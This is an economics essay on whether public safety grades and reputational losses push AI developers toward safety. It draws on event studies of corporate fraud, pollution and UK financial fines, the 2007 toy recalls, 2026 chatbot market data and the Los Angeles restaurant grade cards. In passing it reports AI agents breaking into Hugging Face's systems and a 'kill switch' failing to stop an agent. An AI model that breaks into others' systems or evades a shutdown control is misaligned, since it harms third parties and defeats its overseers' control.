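Suppose the shares of a company worth $10 billion fall by 3% on a day when the market's movement would predict a fall of 1%. The abnormal loss is 2%, or $200 million. If the company has to pay a $50 million fine, the reputational loss is the remaining $150 million.

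The remainder can also include the profit a firm loses when it has to stop an illegal practice, even if all its customers stay, and the cost of further lawsuits that investors expect but the researcher hasn't counted. News of misconduct may also leak before the official announcement, so that part of the fall comes too early to be included. A large loss should worry other managers, but an event study doesn't directly measure whether they behave any better.

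### Harm to customers and investors, and harm to everyone else

Accounting fraud brings some of the largest reputational losses. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied all 585 firms that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pursued for misstating their finances between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per firm. The paper estimated the reputational penalty at more than 7.5 times the legal one, which on that average would be about $176 million. It defined the reputational penalty as the value of future cash that the firm would lose through lower sales and worse terms from lenders and trading partners.

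In these cases the victims included the investors who set the share price. They had relied on the accounts to value the firm, and the fraud gave them reason to doubt everything else its managers told them.

The result for pollution is very different. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies lost a statistically significant amount of market value when they broke environmental laws, but that the loss was about as large as the legal penalties. Larger penalties also went with larger losses, so shareholders seem to have priced in the penalties and little else. The sample covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, measured over two days around the first press report, according to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova. The researchers could document fines for only 148 of the violations, so the comparison with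 legal penalties covers less than a third of the sample.

The finding has held up in later data. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the original result and then repeated the analysis on newer cases. Share prices fell by less than before, and the reputational penalty was again statistically insignificant on average. Wehrly also worked on the original paper, so the replication isn't wholly independent. Still, the newer results make it harder to argue that investors have started to punish polluters as public concern about the environment has grown.

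Comparing fraud with pollution across two papers is a crude test, because the offences differ in much more than who gets hurt. For example, false accounts bear directly on what a share is worth, while a chemical spill may not. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) makes a cleaner comparison because it covers both kinds of victim in one set of cases.

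The study used a peculiarity of British regulation. During the period studied, the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) and the London Stock Exchange announced nothing until they had established misconduct and settled the penalty, so investors learned of the offence and the fine together. Shareholder lawsuits were also practically unknown. In the United States, by contrast, news of misconduct can come out over several years, through rumours, an investigation, a verdict, a fine and private lawsuits. The two British bodies announced 341 enforcement cases between January 2001 and January 2011, but the event study could include only those against firms with traded shares.

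Reputational losses averaged nearly nine times the fines, but they appeared only where the misconduct had hurt customers or investors. Share prices did not react when the FSA fined a firm for harming third parties, such as other traders or the victims of money laundering. In a 2011 version of the paper, Armour and colleagues reported a weakly positive reaction to such fines. They also tested and ruled out the possibility that the losses were just the profits firms gave up by stopping the misconduct.

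In the testing example, a $50 million fine alone adds $2 million to the expected cost of skipping the tests (0.04 × $50 million). If the victims are customers and the reputational loss is nine times the fine, the total loss is $500 million and the expected cost rises to $20 million, which equals the cost of the tests. If the victims are strangers, the expected cost stays at $2 million.

Armour and colleagues' explanation is that a customer who reads that her bank cheated its customers learns something about how it may treat her. If she reads that it let criminals launder money, her own account is as safe as before. She may be disgusted, but she has no financial reason to leave or ask for better terms. On VoxEU, an economic policy site, they concluded that regulators should set much larger penalties for harm to third parties, since the market adds nothing to the fine.

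I expect the direction of their result is right, but the estimate of zero is less reliable. Two British bodies can't have fined very many listed firms in ten years, and a small sample can easily miss a modest effect.

They also found that the reputational loss did not depend on the size of the fine, whereas in the pollution cases the market loss rose with the legal penalty. This suggests that investors in the British cases were reacting to the news about the firm's conduct. A downgrade carries news but no fine, so it could in principle have a similar effect. Losses were also smaller for larger firms. The authors had expected this because investors already know more about large firms and so learn less from an announcement. Investors may learn very little from a downgrade that follows weeks of front-page coverage.

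However, a fine also comes with a finding of guilt from a body with the power to investigate. A rater usually works from public documents or its own tests, so counterparties may reasonably give its opinion less weight. None of these studies measured the effect of a downgrade.

### Evidence on the other side

Some later work casts doubt on the size of the losses. Haslem, Hutton and Smith (2017) studied a large sample of corporate lawsuits and found smaller reputational losses than earlier researchers had. Armour and colleagues acknowledge this result and suggest that the sample included milder suits, without class actions or regulators. If that is right, the ninefold figure applies to serious misconduct that an authority has confirmed, and the average complaint costs a firm much less. The result doesn't affect the distinction between harm to counterparties and harm to third parties.

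Industrial accidents challenge the split more directly, because companies lose large sums of market value over harm that may fall partly on neighbours of the plant. *The Impact of Industrial Incidents on Stock Market Volatility* puts the loss at $14 million for each injury, and at between $465 million and $720 million where people died. Share prices fell most after incidents that involved safety violations.

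But a deadly accident also brings compensation claims, fines, damaged equipment and lost production, and these totals don't separate those losses from reputational ones. Many of the injured are likely to be employees, who are also counterparties. The figures show that a company can have strong financial reasons to avoid killing people, but not that a later safety downgrade would add to its losses, unless investors took the downgrade as a sign of larger legal bills to come.

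Harm to a third party can also worry a counterparty. Hugging Face was the victim when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, but a business that runs similar agents on its own network could conclude that it is at risk too. Customers rarely learn of a risk to themselves from pollution, since a dirty factory can make a good product. They may learn of one more often from an AI incident, because the model that harmed a stranger is frequently the one they use. Where customers see no such risk, as when Grok altered people's pictures, the evidence from pollution and money laundering is the better guide to how markets will react.

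### When rivals share the blame

Customers often can't tell one firm from another, and then they may punish an entire industry rather than only the firm at fault. Klein and Leffler noted that in the extreme case, where buyers can't identify who made a bad product, its maker bears only a small part of the industry's lost sales, and quality declines across the industry.

*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) models cases where people see each group member's record only imperfectly, so they judge the member partly by the group's past conduct. A member's own conduct then has less influence on how others treat it, and a group can keep a bad name because of its history, even if its members share no bad trait. A new firm with no record would depend most on the group's record.

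In the testing example, suppose that an incident costs the industry $800 million in business. If the culprit bears the whole loss, its expected loss from skipping the tests is $32 million, so the tests are worth the money. If customers blame five developers equally, the culprit loses $160 million and its expected loss is only $6.4 million, so it skips the tests. The other four developers lose a total of $640 million over an incident that they could not have prevented by testing their own models.

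The toy recalls of 2007 came close to this. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission recalled 212 toys and other children's products that year, according to *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2012). (*The Consumer Response to the 2007 Toy Recalls*, an NBER summary of an earlier version, gives 276.) Many of the products had too much lead in their paint, and almost all the recalled toys came from China.

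Freedman and colleagues found that manufacturers with recalls sold fewer toys of the recalled types, compared with their other toys, but their sales of dissimilar toys did not suffer noticeably. Manufacturers with no recalls also lost a lot of sales. In their 2009 working paper, Freedman and colleagues found that toy makers' share prices showed the same spillover across the industry.

Parents seem to have drawn conclusions about kinds of toy, and perhaps about toys in general, more than about particular companies. If buyers of AI products think the same way, downgrading one model may reduce its sales but have little effect on the developer's other products, and innocent rivals may lose customers too. The comparison is limited because a recall itself lowers sales by taking the product off the shelves, whereas a downgraded model can still be sold.

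Shared blame gives rivals a motive to police each other's conduct. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, studied the US chemical industry before and after the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. After the leak, an accident at one chemical company hurt the others more than such accidents had before. This harm shrank once the industry had set up a body to regulate itself.

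This does not show whether the chemical plants became safer or investors merely felt reassured. The difference matters for a downgrade because a body that helps outsiders tell careful firms from careless ones would put more of the loss on the firm at fault, while one that vouches for all its members equally might protect that firm too.

A rating alone can show customers which companies are safer, if the differences between grades are clear enough to act on. It is less useful when the rater downgrades nearly the whole industry at once, as the Future of Life Institute did in July 2026. A customer unhappy with one company then could not have inferred from that company's downgrade alone that a rival was safer.

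### Conditions for a downgrade to work

On this theory and evidence, a downgrade should put most pressure on a company when:

1. The incident harmed its counterparties, or gives them reason to fear for themselves.
2. Outsiders usually learn of such incidents and can trace them to the right company.
3. Precautions make such incidents noticeably rarer.
4. The lower grade tells counterparties something that they didn't already know.
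5. Customers can tell the company from its rivals and can switch to a safer one.
6. The company still has a good name to lose, expects to need it for years, and can win it back by fixing the fault.
7. The expected loss, together with any legal penalty, is at least as large as the saving from cutting corners.

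## Who could make an AI developer pay for a lower grade?

Large business customers probably have the most power to penalize a developer for a lower grade. A few of them can bring in much of its revenue, and they can lose money and customers of their own if a model is faulty. Consumers can leave more easily, but each brings in little revenue.

No AI developer is known to have been downgraded because of an incident, so the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is about how people react to incidents, contracts and company policies. These reactions probably overstate what a downgrade alone would do, because far more people hear of a break-in or a boycott than of a letter grade.

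### Consumers and the Pentagon agreement

Most people use chatbots for free or subscribe by the month, so they can easily switch to a rival. They can tell when an answer is rude or wrong, but not whether the developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities. They could learn something new from a grade, if they saw it. App stores show users' star ratings but not the Future of Life Institute's grade, so anyone who wants the grade has to look for it.

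Consumers reacted quickly to a military contract in early 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, OpenAI agreed to take Anthropic's place in classified systems (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the contract was worth up to $200 million and that some users boycotted ChatGPT in response.

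Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on Saturday 28 February as on the day before. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) used estimates from the app-data company Sensor Tower and found that uninstalls stayed at about three times their usual rate until at least 3 March. One-star reviews rose by 775% on Saturday, then doubled on Sunday. On Monday 2 March, Americans downloaded Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, more often than ChatGPT for the first time.

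The damage to OpenAI was smaller than these percentages suggest. Lee gave no total for the uninstalls, which could still have been small after a fourfold rise. ChatGPT's daily users in the US fell by 13% on the Saturday and 5% on the Sunday, but they were only 2% down on the previous week, so much of the drop may have been the normal weekend lull. ChatGPT's mobile audience was also 60 times the size of Claude's, so a small share of its users switching could greatly increase Claude's audience while barely reducing ChatGPT's.

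Another app-data company, Apptopia, estimates the seven leading chatbot apps' shares of daily users in the US. Its monthly series, *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), covers the months before and after the agreement.

| Month | ChatGPT | Claude | Google Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 57% | – | about 13% |
| January 2026 | 45.3% | 1.5% | about 25% |
| February 2026 | 42% | about 4% | about 25% |
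| March 2026 | 38.7% | 10% | about 25% |
| April 2026 | 38.1% | 13.1% | about 25% |

ChatGPT had been losing share for months before the agreement, mostly to Gemini. It lost 3.3 points in February, nearly all of it before the boycott, another 3.3 in March, and very little in April. On these figures, the boycott did not noticeably speed up the decline.

Claude's gain was larger. Apptopia estimated that its daily users rose by 167% in March, and the number kept growing after the news had passed. The dispute was only one of the reasons. Super Bowl advertisements had already raised Claude's daily users by 11%, and fewer of its users were leaving, according to EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*.

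Many of the newcomers seem to have added Claude without dropping ChatGPT. In the June edition of *Gen AI Chatbots*, Blacker (2026) reported that 65.8% of Claude's mobile users also used ChatGPT in May, up from 58.3% in January, and concluded that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile users. ChatGPT had 12% fewer daily users in the US than at the start of the year, but Sensor Tower (2026) announced that the app passed one billion monthly users worldwide that May.

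OpenAI still responded within days. On the Monday evening its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced changes to the contract that he said would help protect Americans from mass surveillance, KQ2 reported. As Tesla did with its brakes in 2018, OpenAI acted before anyone could have measured a lasting loss of customers. Staff and politicians were also watching, so the uninstalls may not have been the reason for the changes.

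Paying subscribers matter more to revenue than free users, and some say they would leave if the price rose. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price went up by a quarter. Of these, 43.5% said they would keep their plan, 20.3% (14 people) would switch to a competitor and 14.5% (10 people) would stop using AI tools. These are small numbers, and the question was hypothetical. A lower safety grade would presumably drive fewer subscribers away, since it doesn't cost them any money.

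A developer may also have trouble noticing the few users who leave, because turnover is already high. Apptopia estimates that half of occasional AI app users stop using the apps in any given month, and about a quarter of those who have stopped return the next month.

### Why business customers pay for safety

A company that builds a product on someone else's model has more at stake. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) analyses how this affects the incentives of a single developer that sells access to several competing firms. In Tsoy's example, a travel agency's AI chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency, not the developer, then loses reputation or pays a penalty.

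The developer moves first and chooses how much safety training to do. Each agency then bargains with it over a fee, decides how much safety training to add, and competes with the other agencies for sales. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

$$c = a + \frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

where *n* is the developer's safety data and *k* is the data that the agency adds. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the developer's data because it fits the agency's work less closely, and β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as the data grows. No amount of safety data can reduce *a*. Without any extra safety work, accidents would add *b* to the cost of each unit.

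An agency adds data until one more example costs as much as it saves. If each example costs λ, and *A* is the profit that the agency loses for each unit rise in its costs, the total reaches

$$k + n^{\rho} = \left(\frac{\beta b A}{\lambda}\right)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}$$

unless the developer has already supplied more than that. Costlier accidents therefore lead to more safety work. If β is 1, doubling *b* raises the total by 41% and makes accidents 29% rarer.

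The developer also profits from safety, even though nobody blames it for accidents, because a safer model is worth more to the agencies and the developer can bargain for part of the added value. Since it gets only part, it may invest less in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The agencies would gain by jointly paying it to invest more, but each bargains alone.

Tsoy's formulas also imply that costlier accidents don't always put pressure on the developer. As long as the agencies are adding data of their own, another example from the developer only saves them the cost of collecting one, so if *b* rises, the agencies do more and the developer does the same as before. But when there are enough agencies, it is profitable for the developer to do all the safety work, because one round of training serves every customer. A higher *b* then makes the developer invest more. A developer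 with thousands of business customers is probably in this second position for faults that affect all of them.

Competition has two opposing effects on how much the agencies spend on safety. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so each agency spends more on safety than it would if they coordinated to maximise the industry's profit. If there are five agencies, β is 1, and their services are halfway between unrelated and identical, they would aim for about 1.5 times as much safety data as a coordinated group. But competition also reduces the profits that safety protects, and going from two such agencies to five lowers the amount of data each aims for by about 17%.

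When Tsoy adds rival developers, the fee falls but safety investment stays the same. An agency that can switch suppliers can bargain harder, but it values an extra unit of safety no more than before. On this account, a customer who threatens to leave over a lower grade might get a discount on the same faulty model. The discount would still cost the developer money, and if it lasted only until the grade recovered, the developer would have a reason to fix the model.

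The model doesn't cover that possibility, since it has no grades and its firms know exactly how safe their supplier's product is. Real customers know less. For example, a travel agency can try out a chatbot on its own bookings, but it can't inspect how well the developer contains agents during testing. A grade that covered such things could help the agency bargain.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and counts harm to strangers only if it costs a customer money. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no travel agency lost a booking, so Tsoy's analysis would not count that harm.

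### Business customers in 2026

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document required before a company first sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic disclosed that a few customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft, and a few sales channels account for a large portion of its revenue, according to an Associated Press report carried by Mint. If one big customer cut its spending, Anthropic could suffer more than from thousands of cancelled subscriptions. It also courts businesses by stressing safety, so it has a reputation to lose.

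Anthropic also warned that its fight with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases, drop them or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The Pentagon had named the company a "supply chain risk" after Anthropic's refusal. Unlike a safety grade, that label could force other government contractors to stop using Claude (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*).

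Yet Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the previous three months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If contractors left or other customers hesitated, new business more than replaced the lost revenue.

OpenAI's revenue also seems to have grown after the Hugging Face incident, though reports differ on how much. The Business Times put its annualised revenue (roughly a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) above $40 billion in August 2026, and Axios put it near $70 billion in late September. In October a source told Reuters that it had reached $50 billion and that OpenAI projected $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). These figures come from unnamed sources. Axios's figure and the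 $50 billion figure can't both describe the same thing, so Axios may have reported the year-end projection or a different measure of revenue.

Even reliable growth figures would not show that OpenAI escaped a penalty. For example, if its annualised revenue rose from $40 billion to $50 billion but would have reached $55 billion without the break-in, the incident would have cost it $5 billion a year. Reuters' source credited the growth to a new model, GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI said that price cuts on its cheaper models had increased their use. Business customers may also be tied to contracts signed before July.

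Researchers would normally compare OpenAI with a similar company that had no incident. Anthropic is the obvious choice, but it has disclosed similar breaches by its own models, as have Google and Meta, according to The New Republic's *California Sues AI Giant Over Rogue Bot Activity*. Researchers also can't isolate the effect of the grade, because the Future of Life Institute published OpenAI's fall from C+ to C in July, the same month as the break-in.

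### Investors and lenders

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic became the first company devoted to frontier AI to list its shares. The Paypers reported that it sold them at $83 and that they closed the day at about $97, valuing the company at some $1.3 trillion. Until then, researchers who wanted to run an event study on a developer had to use companies such as Google's owner, Alphabet, or Meta, whose share prices depend mostly on other businesses. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) predicted that the shares would become a benchmark for the sector.

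Researchers will now be able to measure large share-price reactions, but not small ones. If the shares typically move 4% a day for reasons unrelated to the market (a guess), researchers can be fairly confident that a one-day fall isn't chance only if it is at least about 8%. For a company worth $1.3 trillion, that is around $100 billion. A downgrade could reduce Anthropic's market value by $10 billion without researchers being able to detect the effect. Researchers also need months of ordinary trading to learn how the shares usually move with the market, so they will struggle to measure reactions to incidents in the first months of trading. Pooling many incidents would help, but the company may not have enough of them.

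Factors other than safety grades also moved Anthropic's valuation in the weeks before its listing. Prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October. They cut this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and cut it again after the Nasdaq 100 fell by 6.4% on 5 November.

Anthropic had also told investors a great deal about safety beforehand. Its prospectus runs to 335 pages, of which 93 list risks. In it, Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any frontier developer could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry", even if its own models were not involved. Toy makers faced the same problem of shared reputation in 2007. But US law requires companies to disclose such risks, and they have good reason to list anything that might later lead to a lawsuit, so we can't infer from the warning how likely Anthropic thinks the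 damage is.

Investors bought the company's shares at an offer price above the planned range of $70 to $78, even though Sustainalytics had rated the company as high risk. That rating was a first assessment rather than a downgrade, but it evidently didn't put off enough buyers to keep the price within the range.

Shareholders who dislike a lower grade can sell, but at Anthropic they can't outvote the founders. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, and a trust set up to guard the company's mission elects four of the seven directors, The Tech Portal reported. Funds that track a share index won't sell over a grade, because they have to hold whatever is in the index. The research firm Intropic estimated that these funds would buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year, according to Khaleej Times.

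Investors who sell their holdings put pressure on managers mainly when the company needs more money. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, but had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. It owes $69.8 billion of that within a year. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNBC that the company would like to borrow at some point and hopes for an investment-grade credit rating.

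Lenders could then become important. They want to be repaid, so they would react to a safety grade if it helped them predict lawsuits or lost customers. On $100 billion of debt, an extra quarter of a percentage point of interest costs $250 million a year. Two years of that would reach the $500 million that an incident had to cost the developer in the testing example before the tests paid for themselves. For now, this is only a possibility, and a well-known incident might raise the interest rate even without a downgrade.

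### Insurers

Unlike customers, a developer's liability insurer has a financial reason to care about harm to people who never bought the product, because it may have to pay if the law makes the developer compensate them. Car insurers fund crash tests for the same reason. An insurer can ask for internal documents before it agrees to cover a developer, and can raise the premium or refuse to renew when the policy runs out.

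But the premium may be too small to matter. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion, and a downgrade convinces the insurer that the yearly chance of a full claim is 2% rather than 1%. Its expected payout rises by $10 million a year. Anthropic took in that much about every 80 minutes between July and September.

Insurers may be unable to cover the largest harms. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported Anthropic's warning that any single insurer, and perhaps even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to insure against a catastrophic AI incident. An insurer that covers only the first few billion dollars of damage has no reason to charge for the rest, so its premiums would encourage a developer to avoid ordinary accidents much more than catastrophes.

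### Employees

A developer's staff see far more of its safety work than outsiders do, so a rater's grade will rarely surprise them. People considering a job offer could learn more from the grade, since they have to judge the company from outside.

Employees have put pressure on AI developers even without a safety grade to cite. On 26 February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, more than 100 Google workers wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to ask for limits on military use similar to those Anthropic wanted, Fortune (2026) reported. The same day, Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company would push for the same limits as Anthropic. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon a day later.

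David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI, left after more than three years and explained why in The Atlantic. He argued that the company fixes safety problems only after they appear, citing the Hugging Face break-in and a "kill switch" that later failed to stop an agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. He left in response to incidents and to how the company works, and one resignation doesn't show whether OpenAI now finds it harder to hire or keep people.

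Resignations are an awkward form of pressure because the employees who care most about safety are likely to leave first, and the developer then has fewer people to make the repairs a downgrade is meant to prompt. Robinson wrote that he should have stayed and fought for a change of thinking, but that the pace inside the company made this nearly impossible.

Money can also give employees a reason to stay. At Anthropic's listing, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares from the first day, but most existing holders had to keep the rest for up to 180 days. Someone whose savings are in the company's shares may be reluctant to criticise it in public, or may want it to avoid anything that would lower their price.

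### Politicians and courts

Officials can act on a developer's reputation without being its customers, and they can impose penalties that no boycott could. They may punish caution rather than carelessness. In February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company had insisted on limits to military use. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and found that the government had retaliated against it. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, Nolan reported. A developer that follows this dispute could conclude that a reputation for caution will hurt it with the federal government, even if customers value it.

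Politicians may also respond to one company's incident by making demands of the whole industry. After the Hugging Face break-in, Democrats in Congress, including Ro Khanna and Lori Trahan, proposed bills to regulate AI. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and Meta as well as OpenAI, signed a White House document promising to police themselves. Such measures could make the industry safer, but they make careful firms bear the consequences of an incident along with careless ones, as customers do when they can't tell firms apart.

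In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in and accused it of endangering the public by failing to safeguard its models. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had found. The suit concerns the incident itself, and a state can bring such a case whether or not any rater has changed a grade. A lower grade could still have a small effect by drawing an official's attention to a company or supporting a claim that its managers had fair warning.

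Courts matter most when the victims are outsiders, because share prices have barely reacted to that kind of harm beyond the legal penalty. But a court order doesn't always change how much a developer spends on safety. In an extension of his model, Tsoy found that moving part of an existing liability from customers to the developer leaves safety investment unchanged, because the developer raises its fees to cover the cost. A new liability raises investment if safety work can remove most of it. If the developer would pay about the same however careful it was, the liability mainly lowers profits, and safety investment can fall.

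## Did public grades make restaurants, nursing homes and cars safer?

Public grades raised restaurants' inspection scores and led customers to choose better-rated restaurants and nursing homes. The evidence that the grades prevented illness or injury is much weaker, and the most famous such result, from Los Angeles restaurants, has not held up.

Public grades should suit these industries well. For example, the people who read a hygiene card in a restaurant window are the ones who could get sick from eating there.

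A grade can change a firm's score, its sales, its conduct and the harm it does, but these don't always change together. A restaurant's score may rise from 88 to 90 because the cooks started washing their hands, or because the inspector overlooked a dirty shelf. If the kitchen is cleaner, that prevents illness only if the dirt was making people ill.

### The Los Angeles grade cards

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. The county government voted for grade cards within a month, and its inspectors began issuing them on 16 January 1998. Inspectors had long scored restaurants out of 100, but diners rarely saw the results. Under the new system, restaurants that scored 90 or more got an A, those in the 80s a B and those in the 70s a C. Restaurants that scored lower got a card showing their numerical score.

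Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used this as a natural experiment, meaning a change that researchers didn't arrange but can use to compare those it affected with those it didn't. Inspectors visited at random times, so some restaurants received cards months before others. The county's 88 incorporated cities also chose when to make display compulsory, and until they did, it was voluntary. Jin and Leslie matched inspection results from 1996 to 1998 with the sales-tax records of 13,544 restaurants, and separately studied hospital admissions across California.

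The average score rose from about 75 to about 90 over those three years, but the cards account for less than a third of the rise. In July 1997 the county stopped inspectors from deducting points for their overall impression, which alone added about 8 points, and it changed the scoring again in March 1998. After allowing for both changes, Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory cards raised scores by 4.4 points and voluntary ones by 3.25.

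Before restaurants had to display grade cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Under compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. The analysis compared each restaurant with itself at other times, so the gap between A and B is a reasonable guide to how much revenue a restaurant loses when it drops from an A to a B. That is about $13,000 a year for a restaurant with the average revenue of $260,000.

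The county also let restaurant owners pay $161 for an extra inspection, up to once a year, because officials worried that a restaurant might carry a low grade for months over a fault it had already fixed. The fee equals about five days of the revenue gap between an A and a B, although the owner keeps only part of that revenue as profit.

Where display was voluntary, restaurants with a B or C did not do significantly worse than those with an A. Jin and Leslie attribute this to news reports that had stressed compulsory display, which led diners to assume that a restaurant without a card was still waiting for its inspection rather than hiding a bad grade.

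### Cleaner kitchens or kinder inspectors?

Before the cards, the distribution of scores was smooth. Afterwards it had a tall spike at 90, the lowest score that earned an A, and a smaller one at 80. Restaurants may have stopped improving once they reached 90, since a higher score brought no further reward. Jin and Leslie thought it more plausible that inspectors were overlooking a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of the next grade.

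Inspectors can't easily ignore faults in the building, such as poor ventilation or damaged walls, because a colleague may notice on the next visit that the fault has been there for some time. Points lost for these faults fell by 19%, so the rise in scores probably reflects some real repairs as well as inspectors' generosity, but nobody knows how much of each.

The share of restaurants with an A rose for years, from 58% when grading began to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project. We can't tell from that figure alone whether kitchens were cleaner. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, focusing on San Diego and New York. It concluded that New York's inspectors differed too much from one another for the city's grades to be reliable, and that grading had distorted how the city used its enforcement resources.

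### Did fewer people fall ill?

Jin and Leslie used hospital admissions to show that the improvement was real. In 1998, admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles but rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. In their full analysis, they estimated that compulsory cards reduced these admissions by about 20%. They also tried to separate the effect of diners moving to cleaner restaurants, and concluded that this could not explain the whole fall.

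Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted restaurant grading after the paper came out. Officials or commentators cited its finding on illness in 61% of the policy debates identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019).

Ho and colleagues had believed it too. They were designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding King County. They planned to measure hospital admissions, but these varied so much by chance that the trial could easily have missed even a 20% fall. To learn why Los Angeles had been different, they gathered hospital records from 1983 to 2009 and reports of salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning, going back to 1964.

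The longer records showed a huge salmonella outbreak in Southern California that peaked in the mid-1990s. Investigators traced much of it to eggs from a single large ranch, and egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter hygiene. Cases then fell across the region, including in Orange County, which borders Los Angeles and had no restaurant grades.

| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
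|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grade cards begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Northern California had largely escaped the outbreak, so it saw no similar fall later. Because Jin and Leslie used the rest of the state for comparison, they mistook the end of the outbreak for an effect of the cards.

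Ho and colleagues confirmed this with a placebo test. They applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grade cards in 1998. None had changed its grading policy in those years, yet the method produced an estimated reduction in admissions about as large as the one for Los Angeles.

They also found a fault in the statistical model. The original design called for three comparisons: before and after the cards, Los Angeles and elsewhere, and food-related illness and other digestive disorders. If $\Delta F$ is the change in the logarithm of food-related admissions and $\Delta D$ the change for other digestive disorders, the effect of the cards is

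$$\delta = (\Delta F_{LA} - \Delta F_{control}) - (\Delta D_{LA} - \Delta D_{control})$$

The first bracket removes changes in food poisoning that also happened elsewhere. The second removes anything that affected all digestive admissions in Los Angeles, such as a change in how readily hospitals admitted patients.

But Jin and Leslie's model assumed that $\Delta F_{control}$ and $\Delta D_{control}$ were equal. In fact, food-related admissions were falling while the others were rising. With the rest of Southern California as the control, food-related admissions changed by −0.19 in both places, and other admissions rose by 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 elsewhere. The effect is then

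$$(-0.19 + 0.19) - (0.08 - 0.09) = 0.01$$

which is practically nothing. The original model instead gave the control area a single change of −0.05 for both kinds of illness. Fitted to the same data, it produced an effect of −0.28, a fall of about 24%.

When the comparison was with all of California, correcting the model shrank the estimated effect of compulsory cards from −0.31 to −0.20, which was still statistically significant. The estimate lost significance once Ho and colleagues also reduced the influence of the outbreak, either by using Southern California as the control or by counting campylobacter, the other leading bacterial cause of food poisoning.

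Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They accepted that the fall in Los Angeles did not differ significantly from that in the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the cards might have made restaurants safer there too.

Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, gave several reasons to doubt that Los Angeles's grade cards reduced illness across Southern California. The region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as Hartford is from New York. Illness had been falling since 1994, four years before the first card. Any benefit should also have appeared first in Los Angeles and grown as inspectors handed out cards, but Jin and Leslie's original model found the full effect across the region within the first quarter of 1998. That is hard to believe,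 because their own data show that restaurants spent about 85% of their days that quarter without a card.

The critics have the better case. Handan-Nader and Ho noted that Jin and Leslie, in their reply, also agreed that estimates from the corrected model were "more trustworthy". But the cards may still have prevented some illness. With Southern California as the control, the corrected estimate for compulsory cards is 0.00 with a standard error of 0.10, which is compatible with a change between an 18% fall and a 22% rise. The findings on scores and revenue also stand, since Ho and colleagues did not re-examine them.

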